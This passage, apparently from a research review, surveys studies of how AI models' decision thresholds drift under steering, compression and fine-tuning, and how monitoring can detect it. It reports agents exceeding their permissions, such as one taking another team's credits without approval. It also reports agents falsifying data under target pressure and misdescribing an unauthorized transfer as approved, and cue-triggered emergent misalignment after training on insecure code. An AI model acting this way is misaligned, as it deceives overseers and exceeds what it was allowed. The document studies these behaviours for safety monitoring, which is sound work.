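An assistant may fail to act because it doesn't recognize that action is needed, or because it recognizes the need but is reluctant to act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate these explanations with a test called FLIPACT. Borrowing terms from signal-detection theory, they call a model's ability to tell warranted actions from unwarranted ones its *sensitivity*, and the amount of evidence it requires before acting its *criterion*. A smoke alarm that responds to toast as if it were a fire has poor sensitivity, while one that distinguishes the two but sounds too late has too high a criterion.

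Each FLIPACT question describes a physical problem and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. If v is the distance and direction of the current state from normal, and m is the change the tool makes, the evidence for using it is

|v| − |v + m|.

Suppose a room is two steps too dry, so v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it back to normal and scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps makes things worse and scores −3. If the room is three steps too wet, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The correct answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero, so it reverses for each tool even though the model needs the same knowledge about the tools in both cases.

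Dong and colleagues put 1,880 questions to 44 open models and fitted each model's answers with

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (score − τ))).

The slope, a, measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ (tau), is the score at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A model with a positive τ says "yes" less often than the rule warrants. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured well had a positive τ. The median rates for these 21 models follow a curve that looks little like a gradual slope.

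| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rate of "yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of "yes" jumps between −1 and 0, and Dong and colleagues found this jump statistically significant in 19 of the 21 models. The rate is nearly flat on either side, so the models respond to whether a tool helps or harms but hardly at all to how much. The jump comes one step early because the models also accept actions that slightly overshoot and leave the problem no better. In nine models the rate never reached 50%, so τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. It is safer to use τ to rank models than as an exact threshold.

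When Dong and colleagues ran nine models a second time, each gave the same answer to between 93% and 100% of the questions. Random guesses would match only about half the time, so guessing does not explain the rates near 50%. The models consistently distinguished between questions with the same score. This is evidence that thresholds vary between situations, but something other than the size of the benefit must determine most of the variation.

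Dong and colleagues also found signs that each model uses one criterion across different types of question. Models that accepted more harmful actions also accepted more slight overshoots, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 27 models. A shared criterion makes clustering more likely because a change in it affects all of a model's choices. Suppose 1,000 helpful actions have scores spread between 0 and 3, and the criterion rises slowly from 0 to 3. If the model responds to the size of each score, it stops taking the least useful actions first and the most useful last. If it responds only to whether a score is positive, all 1,000 actions have the same margin and stop together. Real models seem to lie between these cases, since they gave different answers to questions with the same score.

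The evidence for one shared criterion is weaker outside FLIPACT. A model's criterion on FLIPACT barely predicted its criterion on three of four other tests of when to act, and the correlation on the fourth depended on three models. Dong and colleagues also tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four of those models had seemed cautious mostly because they preferred the word "no".

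But decisions that start at different distances from their thresholds can still move together. Dong and colleagues tested this with *steering*, which shifts a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations and can imitate drift. They steered five models toward acting and tested them on When2Call, a benchmark of decisions about whether to use a software tool. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of choosing the tool rose from 37% to 55%, while gemma-2-9b's rose from 24% to 29%. Among 16 models, 11 shifted significantly toward acting, but only four of those also passed both checks that the chosen direction caused the shift.

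They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which made the change permanent. On the FLIPACT questions held back from training, Qwen3-8B's criterion fell from +2.33 to −2.11, and no model's sensitivity changed significantly. The criterion also moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they could score. Some of this shift came from a greater readiness to say "yes". But on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the two models they checked shifted more than training a preference for "yes" could explain.

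Because starting points differ across benchmarks, some decisions should flip before others, but a single change in the model can push all of them in the same direction. A team could also miss the change if it tracked accuracy instead of how often the model acts. When steering made Mistral-Small-24B use tools much more often, its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, because the extra correct tool uses largely offset the extra mistakes.

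### Where models break rules

For an assistant, deciding whether to use a humidifier is very different from deciding whether to hide a mistake. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's budget was too small to keep its cloud services running. After the official remedies fell short, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

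The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9%. The rate was about 10% in those three tasks and 1.4% in the other four. By the 3/p rule, a team would need to check about 30 runs from the three high-rate tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut, but about 220 from the other four. An average over all seven tasks hides this difference, and drift in one of the low-rate tasks could go unnoticed for a long time.

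Two of the eight versions of each task allowed the shortcut, so not all 86 cases broke a rule. The differences between versions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report imply that about 18 cases came from those two versions. The rate of actual or arguable violations in the other six was still about 5.4%.

Blocking the honest route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the model that success was critical didn't change the number. In the report-or-hide example, blocking the honest route raises c, because the assistant can no longer finish the task honestly. Higher stakes might raise c and h together and leave the threshold in place, or the models may respond more to what they can do than to emphatic wording. Some models also misdescribed what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved",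 which is close to the report-or-hide case, although the record doesn't show that the misstatement was deliberate.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a performance target that they can often reach only by falsifying data or breaking another rule. Each scenario has one prompt that demands the target and another that only describes it as desirable. Stronger pressure produced more violations. The revised version covers 12 models and 40 scenarios, with violation rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

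An aggregate rate can hide many changes within pairs of prompts. Among 473 complete pairs, agents broke the rules under both prompts in 109 and under neither in 284. In 50 pairs they broke them only when the prompt demanded the target, and in 30 only when it didn't. The overall violation rate was therefore 33.6% when the prompt demanded the target and 29.4% when it didn't, a difference of about four percentage points, although the agents' conduct changed in 17% of the pairs. Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance, even though they used the setting that minimizes randomness.

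Similar tasks can also have very different thresholds. In two of the scenarios, an agent has to analyze experimental data, check whether the results meet a statistical standard and write a report. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A team that monitored only the grant reports would have learned very little about how the same models handle journal submissions. Such differences make it hard to predict which decisions will flip first.

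Asking the models what they consider wrong wouldn't establish the order either. When Li and colleagues asked Grok 4.20 to judge its own conduct afterwards, it called 46 of its 49 violations unethical. The weight a model gives to dishonesty when judging an action may differ greatly from the h that governs its behavior under pressure.

### From changed prompts to changed models

A threshold found by changing the prompt can be used to forecast when a choice will flip only if drift changes w alone. Drift might instead lower h, the assistant's aversion to dishonesty, by the same amount in every situation. In the original table of five mistakes, the unrun test flips before the double count as w rises. If w stays at 0.4 and h falls, the double count flips first, after a fall of 2.2, and the unrun test flips after a fall of 2.8. An experiment that varied the cost of reporting would find the same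 switching points today in both cases, so the team couldn't use it to decide which decision to watch.

Training can also change a model's abilities, and its thresholds with them, so researchers can't treat thresholds as fixed while the model is changing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. It predicts that honesty will break down when the ratio between two payoffs equals 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before that training. In one model, a preparatory step raised p from 0.77 to 0.86, which lowered the predicted breaking point from about 1.30 to 1.16. The prediction was only approximate, since honesty survived in all four runs at a ratio of 0.95, where the original model should have begun to bluff.

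Varying the prompt also doesn't measure how fast the model drifts, so it can't give the ratio s/v that determines the lead time. Comparing successive releases comes closer, because the situations stay the same while the model changes. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B that were the same size, and the criterion fell from +2.18 in the earlier one to −1.10 in the later one. On Li and colleagues' scenarios, the rate of violations rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, while five of the nine model families they compared improved. Each comparison gives only a starting point and an endpoint, so it can't show whether decisions flipped one by one or nearly all together in between.

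## Counting changed decisions after small changes to a model

Engineers often compress a language model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They might store each parameter with fewer digits, a method called quantization, or set the least important parameters to zero. The compressed copy differs slightly from the original, and researchers can give both the same inputs and count the decisions that differ. Although compression isn't value drift, it lets researchers directly test whether the number of flips depends on how many decisions have almost no margin.

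In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) counted changed decisions in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding parameters, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Each decision was the choice of the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and a flip was a change in which token was most likely. The original and the altered copy read the same preceding text at every position, so one flip could not cause others later.

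### From margins to flips

A token's margin, g, is the difference between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities. If the leading token has a probability of 50% and the runner-up 30%, g is ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51. A change to the model shifts this margin by Δg, and the token flips if the margin falls by more than g.

Suppose every shift has size d. Only decisions with margins below d can flip, and if ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, they make up a share of about ρ(0) × d. Half of them shift toward zero and flip, while the other half move away. Averaging over shifts of different sizes gives

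flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (average size of Δg) / 2.

Felicio estimated ρ(0) at about 0.097 for the model Gemma-3-4B. A change that shifts its margins by 0.1 on average should therefore flip about 0.5% of its tokens.

This restates the earlier rule that flips depend on the density of thresholds at w. A margin is a distance, so ρ(0) includes decisions on both sides of the boundary and, measured in units of w, equals 2 × f(w). The factor of one-half cancels the 2. In the report-or-hide example, drift toward hiding moves decisions to report closer to their thresholds and decisions to hide further from theirs, so about half the shifts go each way there too. But drift only turns reporting into hiding, whereas an undirected change would also turn hiding into reporting.

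Felicio directly checked the one-half in the formula. Across 372 altered copies, a median of 50.4% of the shifts at low-margin positions went toward the boundary, and no kind of alteration stood out. This supports the formula, but it doesn't show that the alterations had no direction, since steady drift would give about the same figure.

The formula's typical error was at most 9% on each of five collections of text, even though nothing in it was fitted to the observed flips. Some of that accuracy came from errors that canceled. The formula predicts too many flips because margins are less common farther from zero, but it also leaves out flips in which a third token overtook the leader, which were about 13% of the total. Similarly, if an assistant can report, hide or refuse, a forecast based on only two of those options would miss some of its flips.

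The formula holds only for small changes. As Felicio rounded parameters from 8 bits down to 3, flips rose gradually, but at 2 bits, 94% to 100% of decisions flipped.

Measuring the density of margins at zero also takes more numerical precision than models normally use. They usually round their outputs so coarsely that about 1% of tokens are exact ties and no margins fall between zero and the first rounding step. With this rounding, Felicio's estimate of the density was negative for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text. Recomputing the final step at higher precision fixed this for the 42 combinations where Felicio tried it.

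In all 42, margins were most concentrated near zero. Next-token choices therefore lack the gap around zero that training by correction can leave, which helps explain why even slight changes to the model flipped some of them. Many of these choices are presumably between near-synonyms, and training puts little pressure on the model to separate those. A decision about whether to hide a mistake may well have such a gap.

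### How much probability moves

The *total variation distance* between two models is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. If three tokens go from 50%, 40% and 10% to 44%, 46% and 10%, the distance is 6%, and the second token replaces the first as the most likely.

Felicio divided each altered copy's flip rate by its average total variation distance. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So when an alteration moves 3% of the probability, about 3% of the tokens flip.

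The flip rate need not match the average probability moved, because probability could move only at positions where the leading token is far ahead, and then nothing would flip. The two-token case shows where the ratio of flips to probability moved comes from. With margin g, the leading token has probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and a small shift changes that probability by p × (1 − p) × |Δg|. The factor p × (1 − p) is one-quarter at a tie and shrinks as the margin grows, and the area under it over all margins from zero up is one-half. If margins are evenly spread, the average probability moved is therefore ρ(0) × (average size of Δg) / 2, the same as the flip rate. In real models, margins cluster near zero, which raises the ratio, and probability also moves among less likely tokens, which lowers it. These effects nearly cancel.

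The ratio also held up in tests whose criteria Felicio set in advance. On computer code, it stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models. With three models new to the study, it stayed in the expected range for 37 of 38 copies compressed with standard tools or released by developers. However, one model's typical ratio on code fell to 0.91.

Engineers more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the square of a small change. Cutting it to a quarter only halves the number of flips, so a fair number of decisions can flip even when the KL divergence is low. Felicio compared pairs of copies, drawn from different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked the two copies in the wrong order in 10.8% of cases, and total variation did so in 1.3%.

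### Net and gross flips in practice

Counting the flips in each direction shows which way decisions changed, which neither total variation nor the flip rate can show. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) did this in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, but they changed the prompt instead of the model. They had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for two smaller models, then compared the first and final prompts on questions that weren't used in the rewriting.

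| Test | Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net flips | Gross flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a courtroom statement is hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| Whether a courtroom statement is hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| General knowledge in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 of 393 (14%) |
| Removing private details from requests | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 of 38 (26%) |

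The new hearsay prompts changed about a third of the answers but had almost no effect on the accuracy scores. On the privacy test, net and gross flips were equal, as they are in the report-or-hide example.

If each of n flips is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically around √n. Seventeen flips would typically leave a net change of about four, so a net change of one is unremarkable. Ten flips in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries. Counting the flips in each direction therefore gives information about direction that the total number of flips doesn't.

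Comparing the same situations before and after a change can also reduce the number of checks needed to detect drift. With separate samples, telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate took about 2,300 checks on each side for an 80% chance of detection. If the situations are identical and every flip goes toward hiding, about 790 on each side give the same chance, because six flips one way and none the other is statistically significant. Random flips in both directions increase the number of checks needed.

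In many published tests of compressed models, the number of answers that became wrong nearly equaled the number that became right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right. In one test of 198 questions, for example, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely on short tests, and the collection includes only comparisons that people chose to publish.

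Flips in opposite directions don't always balance, and an imbalance doesn't prove that the change to the model favored one direction. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed reward models, which score answers and help train other models, and had them choose the better answer in 2,985 pairs. In one case, 60 choices went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right. In another, a much smaller model lost 258 correct choices and gained 110. Among that model's close calls, wrong choices were almost twice as likely to flip as right ones (30.7% against 16.1%), but it still lost more correct choices than it gained because it had started with more right choices than wrong ones.

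The same thing could happen to a well-behaved assistant. If the assistant in the worked example hides 1% of its mistakes, moving every threshold up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises that rate to about 1.6%. The rate rises even though w stays the same, because more thresholds lie just above w than just below it. A team might mistake this rise for a shift in values when the model had only become noisier.

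### Flips that happen without any change

Some decisions flip when researchers run the same model twice. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed answers was better for each of 500 prompts, using eight sets of instructions. The overall scores all fell between 49.4 and 53.9 on a 100-point scale, but only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete verdicts kept the same outcome (win, tie or loss) in every run.

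Much of this was noise. Rerunning the standard instructions at the setting meant to minimize randomness changed 21.2% of the outcomes and moved the overall score by about one point. Most of the changed outcomes went into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts got the opposite winner. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 points more than expected from reruns alone, while the overall score fell by only half a point.

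In a separate run, Yorke also measured how strongly the judge preferred one answer, on a scale from 0 to 2, and used that as the margin.

| Margin | Outcomes changed by an unchanged rerun | Further changes under other instructions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 points |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 points |
| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 points |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 points |

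Flips were most common near the boundary, as expected from the threshold argument. But decisions near the boundary also flipped most often on a rerun with nothing changed, so a flip there is only weak evidence that a change had an effect. At a margin of 1, different instructions added more flips than a rerun produced. A team that watches only the decisions with the smallest margins will see many flips and may struggle to tell which ones matter.

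Repeating each question helps separate real change from noise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, by having each model answer 2,000 exam questions ten times. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but on 21.3% of the questions the share of correct answers changed by more than sampling noise would explain. Similar numbers of questions improved and got worse. Comparing one answer from each version would have missed 42% of these real changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise.

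### From tokens and verdicts to values

Of these experiments, the one on social bias comes closest to a choice between values. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions. On two tests with fixed answer options, 13–14% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. In open-ended conversations, where another model labeled the responses, the figure reached 21%. Bias could also worsen by up to 18.6% for some groups while improving by up to 14.1% for others, which the averages did not show.

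Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before compression, more of the models' responses flipped, which suggests that small margins cause flips. On one test about social stigma, the models chose "can't tell" with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of responses changed. A gap in the thresholds would produce this result, and a team that tested only such questions would have seen almost no change.

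A count of gross flips can reveal a change that the aggregate rate misses, but it is a poor measure of how serious the change is. Somebody has to read the changed decisions to find out whether any of them matter. Felicio describes two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had nearly the same flip rate on a set of math problems, although one lost 33.3 points of accuracy on them and the other gained 4.8. Shewale and colleagues used the reward model whose 119 flips almost canceled out to choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 math problems. The compressed version picked a different solution from the original in half of the problems, partly because of tied scores, but the final answer differed in only 4.5%.

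Hiding a mistake also takes more than one token. Felicio gave both models the same text at every position, so the results don't show whether continuing from a single changed word could lead a model to hide a mistake it would otherwise have admitted. Compression also differs from a sustained push toward one kind of behavior. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and cautions that the ratio may not hold there, because it depends on changes that affect the model's outputs much as random noise would.

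## Shifting a model's behavior by degrees

Experiments that push a model in one direction in small steps and record its answers at each step provide a more direct test of the threshold argument than compression or comparisons between releases.

Many of these experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

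### Raising the share of bad examples

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of this insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with the share of insecure code ranging from 0% to 100%. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions both without a cue and with one, a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

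| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the cue, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased. For GPT-4o, though, nearly all of the rise came early. The rate was already 22.3% at a share of 20%, and it reached only 25.0% at a share of 90%.

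The frequency of misaligned answers changed much less regularly on individual questions. On some, misaligned answers appeared abruptly once the share passed a certain point, while on others, such as a prompt offering the model one wish, they peaked at an intermediate share and then became rarer. To check that this wasn't noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

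The overall rate was much smoother than the answers to single questions, as expected from the smoothness claim. Differences between thresholds may not fully explain this, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary between samples, and that randomness also smooths an average. The questions that peaked and fell don't fit the simple model, in which each decision flips only once. Their falls also canceled some of the rises in other questions, so the overall rate understates how much the answers changed.

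Someone who asked only the plain questions would have seen almost none of this. By the 3/p rule, where p is the rate of misaligned answers, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer from GPT-4o at the 20% share needs about 13 answers with the cue and at least 750 without it.

Adding a coding cue to a plain question can greatly lower the threshold at which the model's answer flips. Some cued questions flip at a share of 5% or less, while the plain ones hardly change before 90%. A team that watched the cued questions would therefore have ample warning, which it would miss if it watched only the plain ones.

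Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its training data either by changing its general tendencies or by learning to behave badly only in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data counteracts the general change but has little effect on the conditional one. This leaves a gap between the model's behavior in those contexts and its behavior elsewhere, much like the gap that training by correction leaves.

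When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, about 20% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, as were 65% of its answers to prompts that evoked coding. If the 20% figure carries over, a team testing only with plain questions would see a misalignment rate below 0.4% until ordinary chat fell below 10% of the training data, and would see it jump to near 20% once none remained.

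How often the model misbehaves in use would depend on who uses it. If 5% of conversations had the coding-style format, and the conversations resembled the test questions, a GPT-4o trained at the 20% share would give misaligned answers in roughly 1.1% to 1.5% of all conversations. Among programmers who used that format 80% of the time, the same model would do so in about 18%.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip. As the share of poisonous recipes grew, GPT-4.1 increasingly gave misaligned answers even to questions that had nothing to do with the sea.

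Later training on good examples reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the cued questions, about ten times the rate for plain questions. A team would need to check about 730 answers to cued questions, or more than 7,000 to plain ones, for a 95% chance of finding at least one misaligned answer.

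A team that knows what the bad data looked like can test with matching cues, but the right cue may be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also studied *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so the model is less likely to carry it over to other contexts. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the training instruction. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models and produced the name up to 90% of the time in others, although the models differed only in their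 random training seed.

These are separate models trained from the same starting point. They show the results of training on different amounts of bad data, but a single model that drifts through use could change differently.

### How suddenly the change comes during training

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. At each of about eight checkpoints during training, they had the model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The measure of misalignment was the gap in scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions.

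In DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then widened sharply, reaching 3.1 points by the end of one training run and 4.4 by the end of the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were the only models that became misaligned in both of their runs. Three others did so in one run, and most never did.

| Model | Last safe step of 40, first run | Last safe step of 40, second run |
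|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no clear misalignment | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no clear misalignment | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no clear misalignment | 36 |

One run is therefore a poor guide to when the next will go wrong. Each step covers 128 examples, so Qwen3-235B stayed safe for about 3,100 examples with one random seed and about 1,500 with another. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as safe up to the last checkpoint without a statistically significant gap, which may explain some of the differences between models. A model that changes a lot will show a significant gap sooner than one that starts to change at the same time but changes less.

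By the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned an average of 93% of their training task, writing insecure code. The narrow bad behavior appeared before the broad kind. If unintended drift followed the same order, a rise in careless code would be a better early sign than anything in the model's answers to general questions. The GPT-4o results also fit this order. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save checkpoints for that model, so they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At 3% of the usual rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and lost 76.5% of its misalignment, as one would expect if misalignment lies further along the same training path.

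How sudden the change looks depends partly on what it is plotted against. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted misalignment against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples. In most of their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. This may be compatible with the late, sharp onset in DeepSeek-V3.1, since loss can keep falling after a model writes insecure code nearly every time. But people who have to react to drift need to know how fast it happens over time. In some of the runs the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, so misalignment that grew gradually as the loss fell would have risen steeply over time.

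Zhang and colleagues also found that, after the same fine-tuning, harmlessness scores could range from 73 on one question to 99 on another. The model's activations while it read a question, recorded before any training on bad data, predicted 20–50% of the variation in later scores. A team could use such predictions to choose which situations to watch, though it would still miss many. The predictions also depend on which bad data the model will be trained on, because different datasets lowered scores on different questions.

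With differences this large, the aggregate rate can depend heavily on which questions are asked. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues picked their eight well-known questions after seeing the answers, and these gave a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with 6% for the 48 questions they had chosen beforehand.

Some of the reported suddenness comes from the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose sharply in the first phase, nearly vanished after about 40 safe examples, and hardly returned in the third phase. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

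That correction applies mainly to the return to good behavior, since Rao and colleagues did reproduce the original shift to bad behavior. They are also skeptical of internal signs of a turning point. Earlier researchers had found an abrupt rotation in the small set of parameters that fine-tuning adds to a model, and had taken it to mark the transition. Rao and colleagues saw one such rotation in the first phase but none in the later phases, even though behavior changed then too.

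Scoring can also create jumps. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned when a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100. A drop from 90 to 35 would therefore register as no change, while a drop from 35 to 25 would register as a complete change. The raw scores would show both drops.

The amount of bad data is also an unreliable measure of how far a model's behavior has shifted. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each of 5,900 bad answers contributed to misalignment. Roughly, they compared the direction in which each answer pushes the model's parameters with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. They then tested the estimates by retraining the model, OLMo 3 7B, on selected parts of the data.

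Training on the full set of bad career advice led to a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of it made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the most influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%. The differences were larger when the model was trained on small selections. One 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, gave a rate of up to 60%, and another 5% gave only 20%. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into tenths and trained on one tenth at a time, the rate fell more or less gradually from the most influential tenth to the least, so a few especially toxic examples don't explain the differences.

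The lead-time formula assumes a steady drift speed, v. Suppose a developer retrains an assistant every week on 300 examples from its own work, a few of them bad. Even with the same amount of data each week, v could vary several-fold. The developer couldn't be very confident in correcting for this using another model's list of dangerous examples, because the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

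### Turning up the strength of steering

With steering, researchers set the size of the push directly, through the strength, α, of the direction, v, that they add to the activations, h:

h → h + α × v.

To find the direction, they usually take the average activations on examples that show a behavior and subtract the average on examples that don't.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how next-token probabilities change as the steering strength, α, grows in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In this model, each token has a fixed value, m, which is large if the token is much more common in examples with the behavior than in those without it. Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(α × m), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

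A token therefore gains probability only while its push is above the average push, weighted by the current probabilities. That average keeps rising because strongly pushed tokens take up a growing share of the probability. Most tokens gain probability for a while and then lose it. In an invented example, an assistant can admit a mistake (push 0), describe it vaguely (push 1) or hide it (push 2).

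| Strength α | Admits it | Is vague | Hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

Vague answers peak at a strength of about 2.25, then decline as the assistant moves to outright concealment. Someone who tracked only vague answers would think the problem was receding. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the combined probability of all tokens that express the target behavior follows a simpler, rising S-curve. Counting a whole category of bad answers is therefore safer than counting any one kind.

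In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, misalignment on some questions peaked and then fell as the share of insecure code rose. A similar competition might explain this, if a third kind of answer took over at high shares. The researchers did not identify the cause.

The proofs make assumptions that real text violates, such as that every token belongs to exactly one concept and each context contains only one concept. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models. They also show that the peak comes at a different strength in each context, so a strength that barely affects one conversation may already be past the peak in another.

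Earlier experiments had shown how differently inputs can respond to the same push. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of two-option questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the difference between the scores the model gave to the two options, which is the decision's margin, and fitted a line to its change with strength. If the target option starts out behind by g and gains s for each unit of strength, the decision flips at

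α = g / s.

With g = 2, a question with a slope of 2 flips at a strength of 1. A question with a slope of 0.5 flips at a strength of 4, which is far outside the tested range. A question with a negative slope moves away from its threshold and never flips.

Slopes varied widely within every set of questions. In several sets, almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was labeled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when constructing the direction.

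When slopes vary, decisions flip at different points even if they start with the same margin. That should make the aggregate rate change more gradually, but it also makes margins less useful for predicting which decisions flip first. The decision closest to its threshold may have a slope near zero, while one farther away responds strongly and flips before it.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable in Llama 2 7B, one of the two models Tan and colleagues used. A steering direction is an average over many pairs of examples. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the average direction. Braun concluded that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

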